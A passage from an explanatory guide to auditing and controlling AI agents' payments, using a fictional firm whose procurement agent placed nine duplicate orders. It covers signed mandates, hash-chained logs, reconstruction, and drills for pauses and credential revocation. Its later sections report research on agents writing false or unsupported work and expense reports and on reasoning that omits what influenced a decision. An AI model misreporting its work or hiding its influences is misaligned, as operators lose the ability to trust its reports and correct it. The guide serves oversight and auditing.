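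Each service creates its own identifiers, and Fennick should store them all beside the purchase ID. Engineers often follow a request from one service to the next using a trace ID, a code that programs pass along with the request. A trace ID can't replace the purchase ID, because the order, the capture and a refund may happen on different days and have different trace IDs. Many tracing tools also keep only a sample of requests, which is enough for finding slow software but not for accounting.

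### Signed evidence under AP2

In most of these arrangements, Fennick has only its own copy of what the supplier offered. Under AP2, the supplier signs it. If the connector supplier accepted AP2, the purchase would produce evidence in this order:

1. An employee approves two open mandates. The checkout mandate sets which items the agent may buy and from whom. The payment mandate sets conditions such as the maximum amount. AP2 requires the approval screen to be ordinary software, not a language model.
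2. The agent fills a cart, and the supplier returns a signed checkout with the items, the price and the terms.
3. The agent's software calculates a hash of the signed checkout. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and changing even one character of the data produces a different code.
4. The agent's key signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain the hash, which ties the payment to that one cart.
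5. The credential provider checks the payment mandate, and the supplier checks the checkout mandate against its own checkout and the employee's conditions.
6. The supplier signs a checkout receipt with the order number, and the payment processor signs a payment receipt with a payment ID. Each receipt contains the hash of the mandate it answers.

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* uses a $199 pair of sneakers as its sample purchase. The closed checkout mandate for this purchase contains the same hash as the sample payment mandate. In a dispute, anyone with the documents can recalculate the hash from the signed checkout, check it against both mandates, and confirm that each receipt refers to the right mandate.

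If every check succeeds, Fennick can prove what the supplier offered, that the agent's key was used to accept it, and which conditions the employee had approved. The supplier couldn't later claim that the order was for ten boxes, and Fennick couldn't claim that it had ordered a different part.

The evidence doesn't prove that the goods arrived. *Get In, Decide, Prove* adds that a signed cart may still differ from what the person asked for, and that mandates help only with merchants that have adopted them. Fennick's nine connector orders could all have had valid signatures and receipts. The open mandate would have blocked the repeats only if it had limited the number of purchases.

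AP2's *Payment Mandate* also has no standard field for the workflow run or the requisition. Its budget condition caps spending under one mandate but doesn't identify a department's budget. Fennick can store the checkout's hash in its purchase record to link that record to the checkout without showing suppliers how the company organizes its work.

The payment mandate expresses 180 dollars as 18000, in cents, while the sample budget in the documentation is 1000.00. Fennick's record should always state the unit to help prevent errors when someone copies an amount.

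AP2 doesn't specify how to store or retrieve this evidence. The supplier may have the checkout documents, and the credential provider and payment processor may have the payment documents, but only the agent's side is likely to have both. AP2's designers say an automatic way to request a checkout mandate would be useful, but they haven't defined one. As soon as the mandates and receipts arrive, Fennick should copy them into storage the agent can't edit.

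Fennick should also keep the complete open mandates. To protect privacy, the agent shows each party only the conditions that party needs to check, according to AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*. The rest appear as hashes mixed with random data, so nobody can recover them from the supplier's copy. If Fennick loses the original, it may be unable to prove everything the employee approved.

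### Detecting changes to the log

Someone who can edit Fennick's log could hide a bad purchase by changing its amount. Hash chaining makes such changes detectable. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design in which each record contains a sequence number, the previous record's hash and its own hash, which depends on the previous one. A program can recalculate the chain from the start and report the first record that doesn't match.

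Real systems use a hash function such as SHA-256, which covers the whole record and which nobody can practically reverse. A toy version shows how the chain works. Multiply the previous hash by 31, add the amount in dollars, divide by 997 and keep the remainder:

new hash = (31 × previous hash + amount) mod 997.

The fourth column shows the hashes for the orders at 13:58, 14:00 and 14:02, calculated from a starting value of zero. The last column shows what the hashes would be if someone changed the second amount from 180 dollars to 18 and recalculated everything after it.

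| Record | Amount | Previous hash | Hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:58 order | 180 | 0 | 180 | 180 |
| 14:00 order | 180 | 180 | 775 | 613 |
| 14:02 order | 180 | 775 | 277 | 240 |

If the forger changes only the amount, the second record's hash should be 613 but is still 775. If the forger corrects that too, the third record no longer matches. The forger can make the chain consistent again by recalculating all the later hashes, but the last hash is then 240 instead of 277. Anyone who saved 277 can tell that the log has changed.

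Fennick therefore has to keep copies of the latest hash somewhere the forger can't reach, such as storage that can't be overwritten. If it saves the hash only on the hour, someone could rewrite the records of any repeat orders placed after 14:00 until the next copy is made at 15:00. They could also delete the newest records, because the remaining records still form a valid chain.

Where Fennick keeps the copy depends on whom it needs to convince. A separate account run by finance may be enough to catch a dishonest engineer, but it won't convince a supplier who suspects Fennick itself. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) raises the same problem for any log that stays under the operator's control, and proposes publishing hashes on a blockchain.

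A hash chain can't reveal a purchase that nobody logged. If the 14:00 order never reached the log, the chain would run from 13:58 to 14:02 and pass every check. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a chained log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The remedy is a second record that the agent doesn't write and that no purchase can bypass, such as Stripe's list of authorizations or the wallet's transfers on the blockchain. A hash chain also doesn't detect entries that were false when they were logged.

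### Which rules require these records

Ordinary tax and accounting law has the widest reach. It covers a company's purchases whether an employee or an agent makes them.

| Rule | What it requires | For how long | Does it cover Fennick's purchasing agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax and accounting law | Records that support the company's accounts and tax returns | In the US, usually three years after filing; in the UK, six years after the financial year; in Germany, eight years for invoices | Yes, in each country where Fennick has to keep accounts |
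| US securities law | Accurate books, and controls to ensure that management has authorized transactions | No single period for purchase records | Only if Fennick's shares or other securities trade publicly |
| PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard | Logs of access to systems that handle card data | One year, with the last three months ready to search | Possibly |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs and human oversight | At least six months | Normally not |

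For a publicly traded company, the rule and approval fields matter most, because they show that management authorized the purchase. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires such companies to assess their financial controls every year. Its seven-year retention period applies to auditors' own papers, though people sometimes cite it as covering all of a company's purchase records.

PCI DSS is an industry standard that companies accept by contract. It covers organizations that store, process or transmit card data. Fennick's agent types only the company's own card number into checkout pages, so Fennick should ask Stripe what its contract requires. Under the standard, a buyer may not store a card's security code after authorization and must make any stored card number unreadable. Fennick avoids most of these restrictions by recording Stripe's card ID instead of the card number. It also has to remove card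 numbers from the agent's transcripts, which may contain everything the agent typed.

The EU AI Act's logging and human oversight requirements apply only to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically, and Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee and interrupt them. Companies that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them and must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

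None of this applies yet, because an amending law postponed the deadlines. The EU published that law on 24 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Zhao gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

Annex III covers areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, recruitment and decisions about a person's credit. It doesn't list buying connectors or data, but a company could still come under the rules by giving its agents other work. For example, if Fennick used an AI system to evaluate employees from the purchases they approved, that system would probably count as high-risk, but producing the data wouldn't by itself make the purchasing agent high-risk.

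### Personal data and deletion

Purchase records contain personal data, such as an approver's identity or the name on a delivery address. If Fennick has an office in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what that office may keep. A company may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and keep it only as long as it is needed for that purpose, with no fixed period set by the regulation. A person can ask the company to erase their data, but the company can refuse while another law requires it to keep the record.

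Fennick should therefore keep different records for different lengths of time. It might keep the purchase record for seven years, which is longer than US tax records usually need to be kept, and the agent's full transcripts for one year. The transcripts can be deleted sooner because they are more likely to contain private messages and other people's details, and because the deadline for a card dispute passes within months. If a purchase is in dispute, Fennick should keep everything about it until the dispute ends.

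Using employee numbers instead of names reduces the harm if the log leaks. The numbers are still personal data under the GDPR, because Fennick can look up who they belong to.

Deleting a record would break the hash chain. The design in *aiAuthZ* avoids this by storing the sensitive details encrypted beside the record and calculating the chain from a hash of those details. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted details, keeps the hash, and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain still passes its checks, and the log still shows that Fennick's spending check allowed P-1047 and when.

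Someone can work out a short detail, such as a name, from its hash. Anyone with a list of Fennick's employees could hash each name and look for a match, so the software should add random data to the name before hashing it and erase that data when it erases the name. Nobody can delete data from a public blockchain, so Fennick should not publish hashes of names there, only the latest hash in its own chain of records.

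## Reconstructing a purchase from the records

On 16 November, Fennick's bookkeeper finds four $180 charges from the connector supplier on the parts card, although the production department asked for only one box. No single record explains all four, so the bookkeeper has to match the charges in Stripe with the reasons in Fennick's purchasing software and the orders in the supplier's records.

### From a charge back to the workflow

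The bookkeeper picks one of the charges and works back from it:

1. Open the charge at Stripe. It gives the card, the amount and the authorization ID. The card's labels name the procurement agent and the parts lane.
2. Search Fennick's purchase records for that authorization ID. It belongs to purchase P-1049.
3. Read the record. P-1049 came from release 3.2 of the agent, in restocking run 5512, for requisition R-208. It used the parts lane's monthly budget, and the spending check allowed it under rule PARTS-02.
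4. Find the checkout in the run's log of tool calls, which are the agent's requests to other software.
5. Compare the supplier's order confirmation and the warehouse's delivery record.

If a record is missing, which one is missing can help explain the charge. A charge with no authorization is probably a forced capture, since Stripe doesn't link every capture to an authorization. A charge with an authorization but no purchase record came from outside the purchasing software, perhaps from a thief or a supplier that had saved the card number.

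A stablecoin payment has to be traced differently. Suppose the bookkeeper can't explain a ten-cent transfer from the research agent's wallet. The address that submitted the transaction belongs to the facilitator, so searching for it leads only to this go-between. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) identifies the payer as the address that signed the payment. On Base, the blockchain also shows the signature's random number, which identifies a single settlement, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026). If Fennick's wallet log contains that number, the bookkeeper can use it to find the session, the agent and the run.

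Solana, another blockchain, has no equivalent event for x402 payments, so the agent's software should save the transaction hash when the payment settles. The settlement response that PayAI documents contains this hash, the network and the payer's address, but not the amount or the item.

The blockchain can't fill those gaps. Ling and colleagues point out that it doesn't show who controls a wallet, and that the web request happens off the blockchain. If the payment went through escrow, the first transfer lists the escrow contract as the recipient instead of the seller.

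### From a workflow forward to its purchases

An engineer who wants to know everything that run 5512 bought works in the other direction:

1. List every purchase record for the run, including refused attempts.
2. Add the purchases of any sub-agents or further runs that it started.
3. Use the saved IDs to find each purchase's authorization, captures, reversals, refunds and deliveries.
4. List all activity on the parts card while the run was active, and look for charges that the first three steps missed.
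5. Group the purchases by requisition, and compare the quantity ordered with the quantity requested.

The fourth step matters because the first three can find only what Fennick logged. Zhao distinguishes, as auditing standards do, between occurrence (a recorded event really happened) and completeness (every event has a record). Following a logged purchase to its charge tests occurrence and can expose invented entries, while following a charge back to the log tests completeness and can expose purchases that were never logged. An operator who does only one of these checks can miss the errors the other would catch.

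A forward trace made the next day is also provisional, because travel companies can be slow to capture charges. If a run booked travel, Fennick should repeat the trace before closing the accounts for that run.

### The nine orders

Run 5512 made nine purchases. The table shows their status as of 16 November, after the supplier had agreed to reverse the orders it hadn't captured.

| Time of order | Purchase IDs | Authorized | Captured | Reversed |
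|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:58 | P-1047 | 180 dollars | 180 dollars | 0 |
| 14:00, 14:02 and 14:04 | P-1048 to P-1050 | 540 dollars | 540 dollars | 0 |
| 14:06 to 14:14 | P-1051 to P-1055 | 900 dollars | 0 | 900 dollars |
| Total | Nine | 1,620 dollars | 720 dollars | 900 dollars |

If the supplier hasn't changed any amounts, the totals should satisfy

authorized = captured + reversed + expired + still on hold,

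and here 1,620 = 720 + 900 + 0 + 0.

Two features of Stripe's records could make this sum wrong. After a full reversal, Stripe changes the authorization's amount to zero, so anyone who added up the current amounts would miss 900 dollars. Fennick can recover the original figures from the notices it saved when Stripe approved the orders. Stripe also uses the status "closed" for both captured and declined authorizations, so a count of closed authorizations could include purchases that never went through.

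All nine purchases have the same run number and the same requisition, R-208. That requisition is for one box of part C-12 and the agent ordered nine, so eight are duplicates. The shared run number alone is weak evidence of duplication, because a restocking run may properly buy a dozen different parts.

The 13:58 order is the genuine one because Fennick still needed the box then. If the supplier had cancelled it before 14:00, the 14:00 order would have been a proper replacement, so the bookkeeper should check for cancellations before counting duplicates. Someone with only Stripe's records couldn't have reached this result, because Fennick might have wanted nine boxes.

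The audit trail also shows that the pause did not fail. The last authorization came at 14:14, after finance ordered the pause but before Stripe confirmed it at 14:15.

### An agent's retry or a merchant's double charge?

Two identical charges can have three different causes, and the bookkeeper can separate them by counting what lies behind each charge.

| Cause | Tool calls to buy | Purchase IDs | Supplier's order numbers | Charges |
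|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ordered again | Two | Two | Two | Two |
| Software resent one request | One | One | One or two | One or two |
| The merchant charged twice | One | One | One | Two |

The Fennick records contained nine tool calls, nine purchase IDs and nine supplier order numbers, so the agent caused the duplicates and the supplier charged for the orders it received.

Resent requests are harder to judge. When a connection fails, the buyer's software may not receive confirmation of whether the first request succeeded. PayPal lets the software attach an ID to many kinds of request, and resending a request with the same ID doesn't create a second payment. x402 has an optional extension for the same purpose. If the trail shows two requests with different IDs for one purchase, Fennick's software is probably at fault, because the seller had no way to recognize the second as a repeat.

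A platform may handle a resent request differently depending on its type. On Solana's developer platform, a transfer resent with the same ID can be answered from the record of the original. For some other kinds of request, the platform may reply that the outcome is unknown, and the software should then check whether the first attempt ran before trying again with a new ID. If the trail shows a new ID after such a reply but no lookup, the software probably retried without knowing whether the first attempt had run.

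Stripe allows several captures of one authorization, for example when an order ships in parts, so more than one capture doesn't always mean a double charge. But two captures of $180 on a $180 authorization are suspect unless the supplier can show a second order.

One purchase can look like several on the balance statement. When a merchant captures a payment, Stripe releases the money it had reserved and then deducts the purchase, which creates several entries. The bookkeeper should count captures instead of entries.

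### Comparing the three records

Reconciliation means checking the operator's log, the payment record and the seller's receipt against one another. The payment record comes from the issuer for a card and from the blockchain for a stablecoin. The next table gives the most likely explanations when one or two of the three records are missing.

| Operator's log | Payment record | Seller's receipt | Likely meaning |
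|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The seller hasn't delivered, or Fennick failed to save the receipt |
| Yes | No | Yes | The seller hasn't charged yet, or the agent paid by another route |
| Yes | No | No | The payment failed or something refused it |
| No | Yes | Yes | The purchase bypassed Fennick's software, as a subscription renewal would |
| No | Yes | No | Theft, a forced capture or a lost log entry |
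| No | No | Yes | A free trial, a receipt meant for another customer or a fake invoice |

When all three exist, they must still match on the amount, the seller and the item. A receipt may not contain enough information to check these details. x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts* describes an extension in which the seller signs its price before payment and a receipt after delivery. The signed offer includes the amount and the payment address. The receipt lists the item's web address, the payer, the network and the time, but has no field for the amount.

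By default, the receipt also omits the transaction hash. The standard software matches a receipt to an offer if the item, network and payer agree and the receipt is less than an hour old. If the research agent bought from the same web address every minute, one receipt could match 60 offers, so Fennick couldn't tell from the receipts which payment was a duplicate. Fennick should ask regular sellers to include the hash, which ties each receipt to one transfer.

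Amounts can also change between authorization and settlement. A lower amount often means a partial shipment. A higher one may include shipping, or the merchant may have asked for approval to charge more, in which case the authorization's history contains a second request. Stripe estimates the dollar amount of a foreign-currency purchase when it approves the charge and sets the final amount at capture. If the authorized and captured amounts match in the merchant's currency, the exchange rate explains the difference in dollars.

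The rules allow some captures to exceed their authorization. Airwallex's *Handle Overcaptures* lists how much excess is allowed, which is 15% for many online purchases, so the supplier could collect 207 dollars for the 180-dollar connectors. A supplier could also collect 575 dollars from a card with a 500-dollar purchase limit, because the limit applies only to the authorization. PayPal's default ceiling is also 115% of the order, but PayPal notes that local rules forbid any excess in some places, including countries under the EU's payment services directive.

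A charge within the allowance can still be wrong. If the supplier collects 195 dollars, the bookkeeper should open the saved checkout page. If the page shows 15 dollars for shipping, the charge is correct. Otherwise, the supplier has to explain the difference.

### Where reconstruction fails

| Failure | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Agents share a credential | A charge fits requests from two agents | Compare both agents' tool calls, then give each agent its own credential |
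| One payment covers several tasks | Several runs or requisitions claim the same charge | Divide the amount among them in the purchase record |
| Refusals are missing | A purchase ID is missing, or the agent made more attempts than the other records show | Log refusals at the spending check, and ask the issuer about the rest |
| Clocks disagree | An approval appears earlier than its request | Match records by ID, then measure and correct the difference |
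| Sub-agents use the parent's name | A purchase has no matching tool call in the parent's log | Collect the sub-agents' logs, and record each one's own name beside its parent's |

When agents share credentials, it may be impossible to tell which one made a purchase. Zhao allows a claim about an agent to be judged supported, contradicted or undecidable. In one of Zhao's invented cases, an email lacks its identifier and the server has lost the log for that hour, so the auditor judges the claim undecidable and names the missing record. Fennick should do the same. If two agents had shared the parts card and their logs were gone, "agent unknown, tool-call logs missing" would be a better entry than a guess.

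The claim that every purchase served a requisition is easier to contradict than to support. A single connector order with no need behind it contradicts the claim. To support it, Fennick has to account for every purchase in the period, which even one unexplained purchase prevents.

When one payment covers several tasks, it is usually one of the coding agent's top-ups. Suppose the first task uses 120 dollars of a 300-dollar top-up and the second uses 60. The card record shows only the 300 dollars, so Fennick has to work out each task's share from the model provider's usage records and carry the remaining 120 dollars forward as credit. Charging the whole 300 dollars to the first task would make it look two and a half times as expensive as it was.

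The operator can only partly control whether refusals are missing from the records. Stripe warns that some declined charges produce neither a notice nor a record, and some never reach Stripe at all. Because Fennick's software numbers each purchase before the agent tries to pay, a gap in the numbers can reveal a lost attempt. If the next order after the incident were P-1057, someone should look for P-1056. Stripe's support staff will want the time, card, cardholder and merchant. The tool-call log can usually supply the time and merchant.

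A small clock error can cause approvals to be matched to the wrong requests. Suppose Fennick's server runs 90 seconds fast, so it logs the nine requests from 13:59:30 to 14:15:30, while Stripe records the approvals from 13:58 to 14:14. If someone pairs each approval with the nearest request, the 14:00 approval goes with the 13:58 order, and every later approval is also paired with the order before its own. The 13:58 approval has no request left to match, which looks like theft. The last request has no approval and appears to come after the pause. Matching by authorization ID avoids these errors, and the constant 90-second gap between the matched records then shows how far to correct the server's times.

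Sub-agents are common enough to plan for. In the file reviews that Smyth and colleagues studied, Claude Sonnet 5 delegated to sub-agents in 61 of 100 runs and Claude Fable 5 in 44. The agents' software stored sub-agent activity in different ways, so the researchers had to collect those records separately to tell what the agents had read in each run. Fennick would need to do the same for purchases, or it could underestimate a run's spending by missing what the sub-agents bought.

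### Why did the agent buy it?

The records show that the procurement agent placed nine orders, but not what led it to place them. Fennick has four kinds of evidence about the cause, some much more useful than others.

The agent's instructions show what Fennick asked for. If Fennick told the agent to order parts for every open requisition, the 13:58 order was within the task. The instructions can't show how the agent interpreted them at 14:00.

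Tool calls are the best evidence of what an agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) separates three records that an agent leaves: its plan, its log of tool calls and its report. The agent writes the plan and the report, while the log shows what it executed. A full log also contains the replies to those calls. If the agent looked up R-208 before each order, and the purchasing software replied "open" because a fault had stopped it from changing the status to "ordered", those replies would give the engineer a specific cause to test.

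An expense report is useful for amounts, but Fennick should check it against the payments. In the *Agent Money Benchmark*, an incorrect expense report was the main fault in 10 of the 175 failed runs. Another 12 failed mainly because of unsupported evidence or deliveries, a category that includes failed deliveries reported as received. The benchmark counts each run under one main fault, so other runs may also have contained incorrect reports. Still, incorrect reports were the main fault in only 10 of all 960 runs, which suggests that agents can usually list a few small purchases correctly. But a report could list all nine connector orders accurately without mentioning that Fennick needed only one.

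Reports that describe work are less reliable than reports that list payments. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 reports, or 37%. It also describes a program that compares each claim with the log. The program scored 93% on a measure that penalizes both missed problems and false alarms, about 13 percentage points higher than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. A similar program could pick out expense reports for a person to read, though the study didn't test it on purchases. It would still need a good log. Among 395 claims that agents had already admitted were wrong or unsupported, 56 had records too thin to establish what was wrong.

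The agent's stated reasoning, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, is the easiest evidence to trust too much because it reads like an explanation. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites earlier research in which, when reasoning models relied on a hint, their stated reasoning mentioned it less than 20% of the time. It adds that reasoning models' stated reasoning is still more faithful than that of models without reasoning training.

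Whether a model's reasoning discloses an influence also depends on where the influence came from. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models clues about a user's preferences, either in the user's message or in a tool result. When a model's answer followed the preference, they checked whether it had stated this in its reasoning. Every model did so less often when the clue came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap.

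If *f* is the share of answers that follow a clue and *v* is the share of those in which the reasoning says so, the share that follow it silently is

*f* × (1 − *v*).

Suppose a "best seller" label on suppliers' pages sways half of an agent's choices, and the agent's reasoning mentions the label in 40% of those. Then the label sways 30% of all choices (0.5 × 0.6) without appearing in the reasoning. The experiment used preferences on matters such as politics and ethics, not sales pitches, so the real figure for purchases could be quite different. But an agent reads suppliers' pages through tools, and the models disclosed least when the preferences reached them that way.

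An agent's stated decisions are more dependable than the reasons it gives for them. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents mostly carry out the decision they state, but that the decision often doesn't follow from their reasoning. The measured gap between statement and action varied tenfold depending on whether the researchers inferred the decision from free text or had the agent mark it explicitly. Fennick should therefore have the agent enter "buy" or "don't buy" in a fixed field before each checkout.

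To find the cause of an agent's action, an engineer can change one thing and run the agent again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this method. In one case, a model misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in only one of 30, so the names had caused most of the errors. An investigation involves 5 to 15 such experiments and costs about one to two dollars in model usage. In reasoning models, they found many behaviors whose cause was hard to predict even from the visible reasoning.

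Fennick could replay run 5512 with a fake checkout page, 30 times with R-208 still "open" after the first order and 30 times with it changed to "ordered". If the agent repeats the order in 28 of the "open" replays and one of the "ordered" replays, the "open" status is a cause of the repeat order, though perhaps not the only one. The replays must use the same release of the agent and the same replies from its tools, so Fennick should save both before an engineer installs a fix.

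## Testing that the stops and the records work

Fennick tested its pause once, by accident, during its incident. Anyone deciding whether to accept a payment system for agents needs more evidence, which comes from drills. In a drill, the operator deliberately stops a lane or traces a purchase, then compares the result with a pass mark it chose beforehand.

### Four measures

- Stop time runs from the order to stop until the last new authorization or, for x402, the last new signed payment.
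- Spending after the order is the total of those new payments, including any that a merchant captures later.
- The unaffected share is the number of successful payments in the other lanes during the drill, divided by the number those lanes attempted.
- The traced share is the number of sampled charges that someone can trace to an agent, a budget and a workflow run, divided by the number sampled.

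In the incident, finance ordered the pause at 14:13, and the agent spent another 180 dollars before the card stopped accepting charges at 14:15. Measuring the stop time by the last authorization, at 14:14, gives one minute instead of two, because the agent didn't try to buy anything in the second minute. If a drill attempts a purchase every ten seconds, the error is at most ten seconds.

The longest stop time that counts as a pass depends on how fast the lane can lose money. If Fennick can accept another 90 dollars of spending on the parts lane, the stop has to work within a minute at the incident's rate of 90 dollars a minute. A research agent looping at one dollar a minute would take 90 minutes to spend as much.

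### Six drills

| Drill | What Fennick does | What it measures | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one lane under load | Pauses the parts lane while all three agents are buying and a script tries a one-dollar order every ten seconds | Stop time, spending after the order, unaffected share | No new authorization after 60 seconds, and no more failures in other lanes than in the hour before |
| Lower a limit during simultaneous purchases | Lowers the limit so that 10 dollars remain, then sends ten two-dollar orders at once | Number and total of approvals | At least one approval and at most five |
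| Rotate a key | Replaces the coding agent's key while it works, then keeps trying the old key | Failed calls with the new key, last accepted call with the old one | No failed calls with the new key, and no accepted call with the old one after 60 seconds |
| Revoke a parent agent | Revokes an agent that has two sub-agents and a purchase waiting in a queue | Purchases under the parent's authority after the order, unaffected share | No such purchase after 60 seconds, while work for other lanes continues |
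| Disable the enforcement point | Takes the server that reviews card charges offline, then makes it send invalid replies | The decision on each charge, the recorded reason, time until an alert | Stripe declines parts charges, as Fennick chose, and someone gets an alert within five minutes |
| Trace a random purchase | Draws charges from Stripe's list and the blockchain | Traced share | Someone traces every charge without asking the agent |

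A drill that blocks charges both on Fennick's server and at Stripe will pass even if one block is broken, so Fennick should also test each block separately.

Stripe's running total lags behind actual spending, so a card limit alone might let all ten orders through. If the limit drill fails, Fennick can repeat it with orders a minute apart. If the limit then holds, the lag probably caused the failure, and Fennick needs to reserve money on its own server.

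The fourth drill includes a queued purchase because stopping a parent agent may not stop work it has already handed on. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that receives a successful cancellation reply, revokes the token and sees the agent's process exit, while a remote worker can still act on a message already in its queue. In the paper's tests, runs that only cancelled the task accepted these late actions, and runs that also blocked the old authority at the point of action refused them. Shutting down the worker would be a mistake if it also had separate authority to work for another lane.

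Some products require several steps to cut off an agent. Okta, which manages logins, says administrators must disable the agent's record, its linked application and its authorization server to stop it from obtaining new tokens. If other agents depend on the same authorization server, disabling it will affect them too.

In the enforcement drill, Fennick should check the reason recorded with each decision rather than only count approvals, because Stripe's Autopilot may have made some of them. Invalid replies need their own test because a server can be online and still send unusable ones. Slash, for example, treats any reply without a success code as a failed request. Fennick should run this drill after the morning's top-up, since the same timeout setting covers both of its cards.

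For the last drill, Fennick should sample each lane separately. In a 30-day month the research agent makes 43,200 purchases. If the parts card is used for 20, a random sample of 60 from the combined list has only about a 3% chance of including a parts purchase. Tracing all 20 parts purchases and drawing 60 from the research lane would be easier.

### Checking a claim of instant revocation

Suppliers often promise that revocation is immediate. Meow's *How to Revoke an AI Agent's Access to Your Business Account Instantly* says that a revoked key stops working at once and that other agents are unaffected. It gives no measurements, and it says that payments already submitted may still complete.

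Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, tested the claim on Google's website that a deleted key could no longer make requests. In each of ten trials, the testers deleted a key and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. Google accepted the last request between about 8 and 23 minutes after the deletion, with a median of about 16. At 90 dollars a minute, the procurement agent could spend another 1,440 dollars if its payment key kept working for 16 minutes after deletion.

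A deleted key could still work after Google had refused a request made with it. A minute after deletion, Google still accepted 79% of requests in one trial and 5% in another, and the rate also varied with the region the requests came from. The delay also depended on the type of credential. Google's service account keys stopped working in about five seconds and its newer Gemini keys in about a minute. Google initially declined to fix the delay but reopened the report in May 2026 as a top-priority bug, so these figures may since have changed.

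A confirmation from the supplier is also weak evidence. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, connected two receivers to eight gateways, which are programs that allow or block an agent's tool calls. In each of 30 rounds, both receivers acknowledged and stored a revocation, but 112 of 225 calls still took effect because the researchers had cut one receiver off from its four gateways. An operator who relied on the acknowledgements would have missed the fault in every round. The share of calls that took effect reflects how the researchers divided the calls, not how often such faults occur.

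Fennick can test a supplier's claim with small real payments:

1. Ask the supplier what "instant" refers to: the confirmation on the screen or the last accepted payment.
2. Make one small purchase to confirm that the credential works.
3. Start making attempts at a steady rate, from every region where the agent runs.
4. Revoke the credential, and note the time on the clock that logs the attempts.
5. Continue for at least 30 minutes, even after the first refusal.
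6. Find the last accepted payment in the issuer's records or on the blockchain.
7. Repeat the test on other days and on every route the agent can use, including card checkouts, saved cards, scoped tokens and x402.

The test is cheap because refused payments cost nothing. Fennick would spend $13.80 if it tried a one-cent x402 payment every second and the credential kept working for 23 minutes.

Card tests need more preparation. A regular supplier might agree to take a series of one-dollar orders, and a spare card would keep the test separate from real parts purchases. Fennick should exempt that card from any rule that freezes it after three quick charges, or the rule will end the test early. It should also ask how the issuer treats repeated refusals. Bitnob, for example, may close a card after 11 failed attempts, which could happen within two minutes.

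If the supplier checks for revocations at fixed intervals, the interval largely determines the delay. The software in *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) checked every five seconds, and its delay averaged 2.6 seconds and was 5.2 at its longest. If Fennick measures a delay much longer than the supplier's stated interval, something else is probably storing old permissions.

### What a test environment can't show

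A sandbox is a test copy of a payment service, and it moves no money. Stripe's *Testing use cases* says that card networks and payment providers don't process sandbox payments, so a sandbox can't show how long a real freeze takes. Stripe's *Testing* advises against load tests in a sandbox because they may exceed limits on the number of requests.

A sandbox is still useful for events that Fennick can't ask a real supplier to cause. According to Stripe's *Testing Issuing*, operators can simulate forced captures and captures above the authorized amount. Fennick could use these simulations to check that its records match each capture to the right purchase.

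Stripe's agreement prohibits testing in live mode with real payment details, so Fennick shouldn't charge its own card through a dummy shop in its own Stripe account. For live drills, it should buy useful things from outside sellers.

A drill run in Stripe's older test mode could change real controls, because some settings there also apply to the live account. Stripe's search results can also lag behind recent changes, so a recent purchase may not appear yet. Stripe recommends looking up recent records by their ID.

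### How much a clean result shows

The calculation behind *APort Vault*'s upper bound also works for drills. If a stop fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, setting the chance of *n* clean independent drills to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

| Clean independent drills | Exact upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
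| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

The bound is the highest failure rate that the drills can't rule out, not an estimate of the actual rate. A stop that has passed 60 drills may be perfect, but it could also fail about once in 20 uses. With one failure in 60, the bound rises to about 8%. If Fennick then repairs the fault, it should restart the count from zero, because the earlier drills tested a different system.

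Repeating a drill on the same setup adds much less evidence than the formula suggests. If Fennick freezes one card 60 times in an afternoon, every attempt uses the same software, administrator key and network connection. All 60 can pass, and the next day's freeze can still fail because the key expired overnight. Ten freezes on each of six days are closer to six independent drills than to 60, and six clean drills give an upper bound of 39% on the failure rate.

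*APort Vault* bases its 0.38% bound on the number of sessions. Treating every evaluation as independent would have lowered the bound to 0.0043%. Liu and colleagues repeated their 30 rounds on a second set of machines and got identical counts, but they don't treat the results as 60 independent samples.

Fennick can make drills more independent by varying the lane, the day, the supplier, the person who orders the stop and what the agent is doing at the time. It can't easily reach a very low bound, because 300 drills would take almost six years at one a week. For the random traces, by contrast, sixty charges drawn at random from a month's list are close to independent samples of that month, although they are weak evidence about the next month.

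A drill should count only if someone tried to pay after the stop. When Liu and colleagues tested a live agent, they recorded "no exposure" instead of a success for three of the 20 runs with a working revocation, because the agent made no further calls in those three. They also kept a failure on the record even if the confirmation arrived later, and Fennick should do the same.

How low the bound needs to be depends on what else limits the loss. At 14:00 on the day of the incident, the parts card had 2,400 dollars left for the month. If the pause failed 5% of the time and nothing else stopped the agent before it reached the card's limit, the average loss from failed pauses would be at most 120 dollars per incident. Fennick might accept a 5% failure rate on the parts card but not on a wallet with a large balance and no spending limit.

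### Who should run the drills, and when

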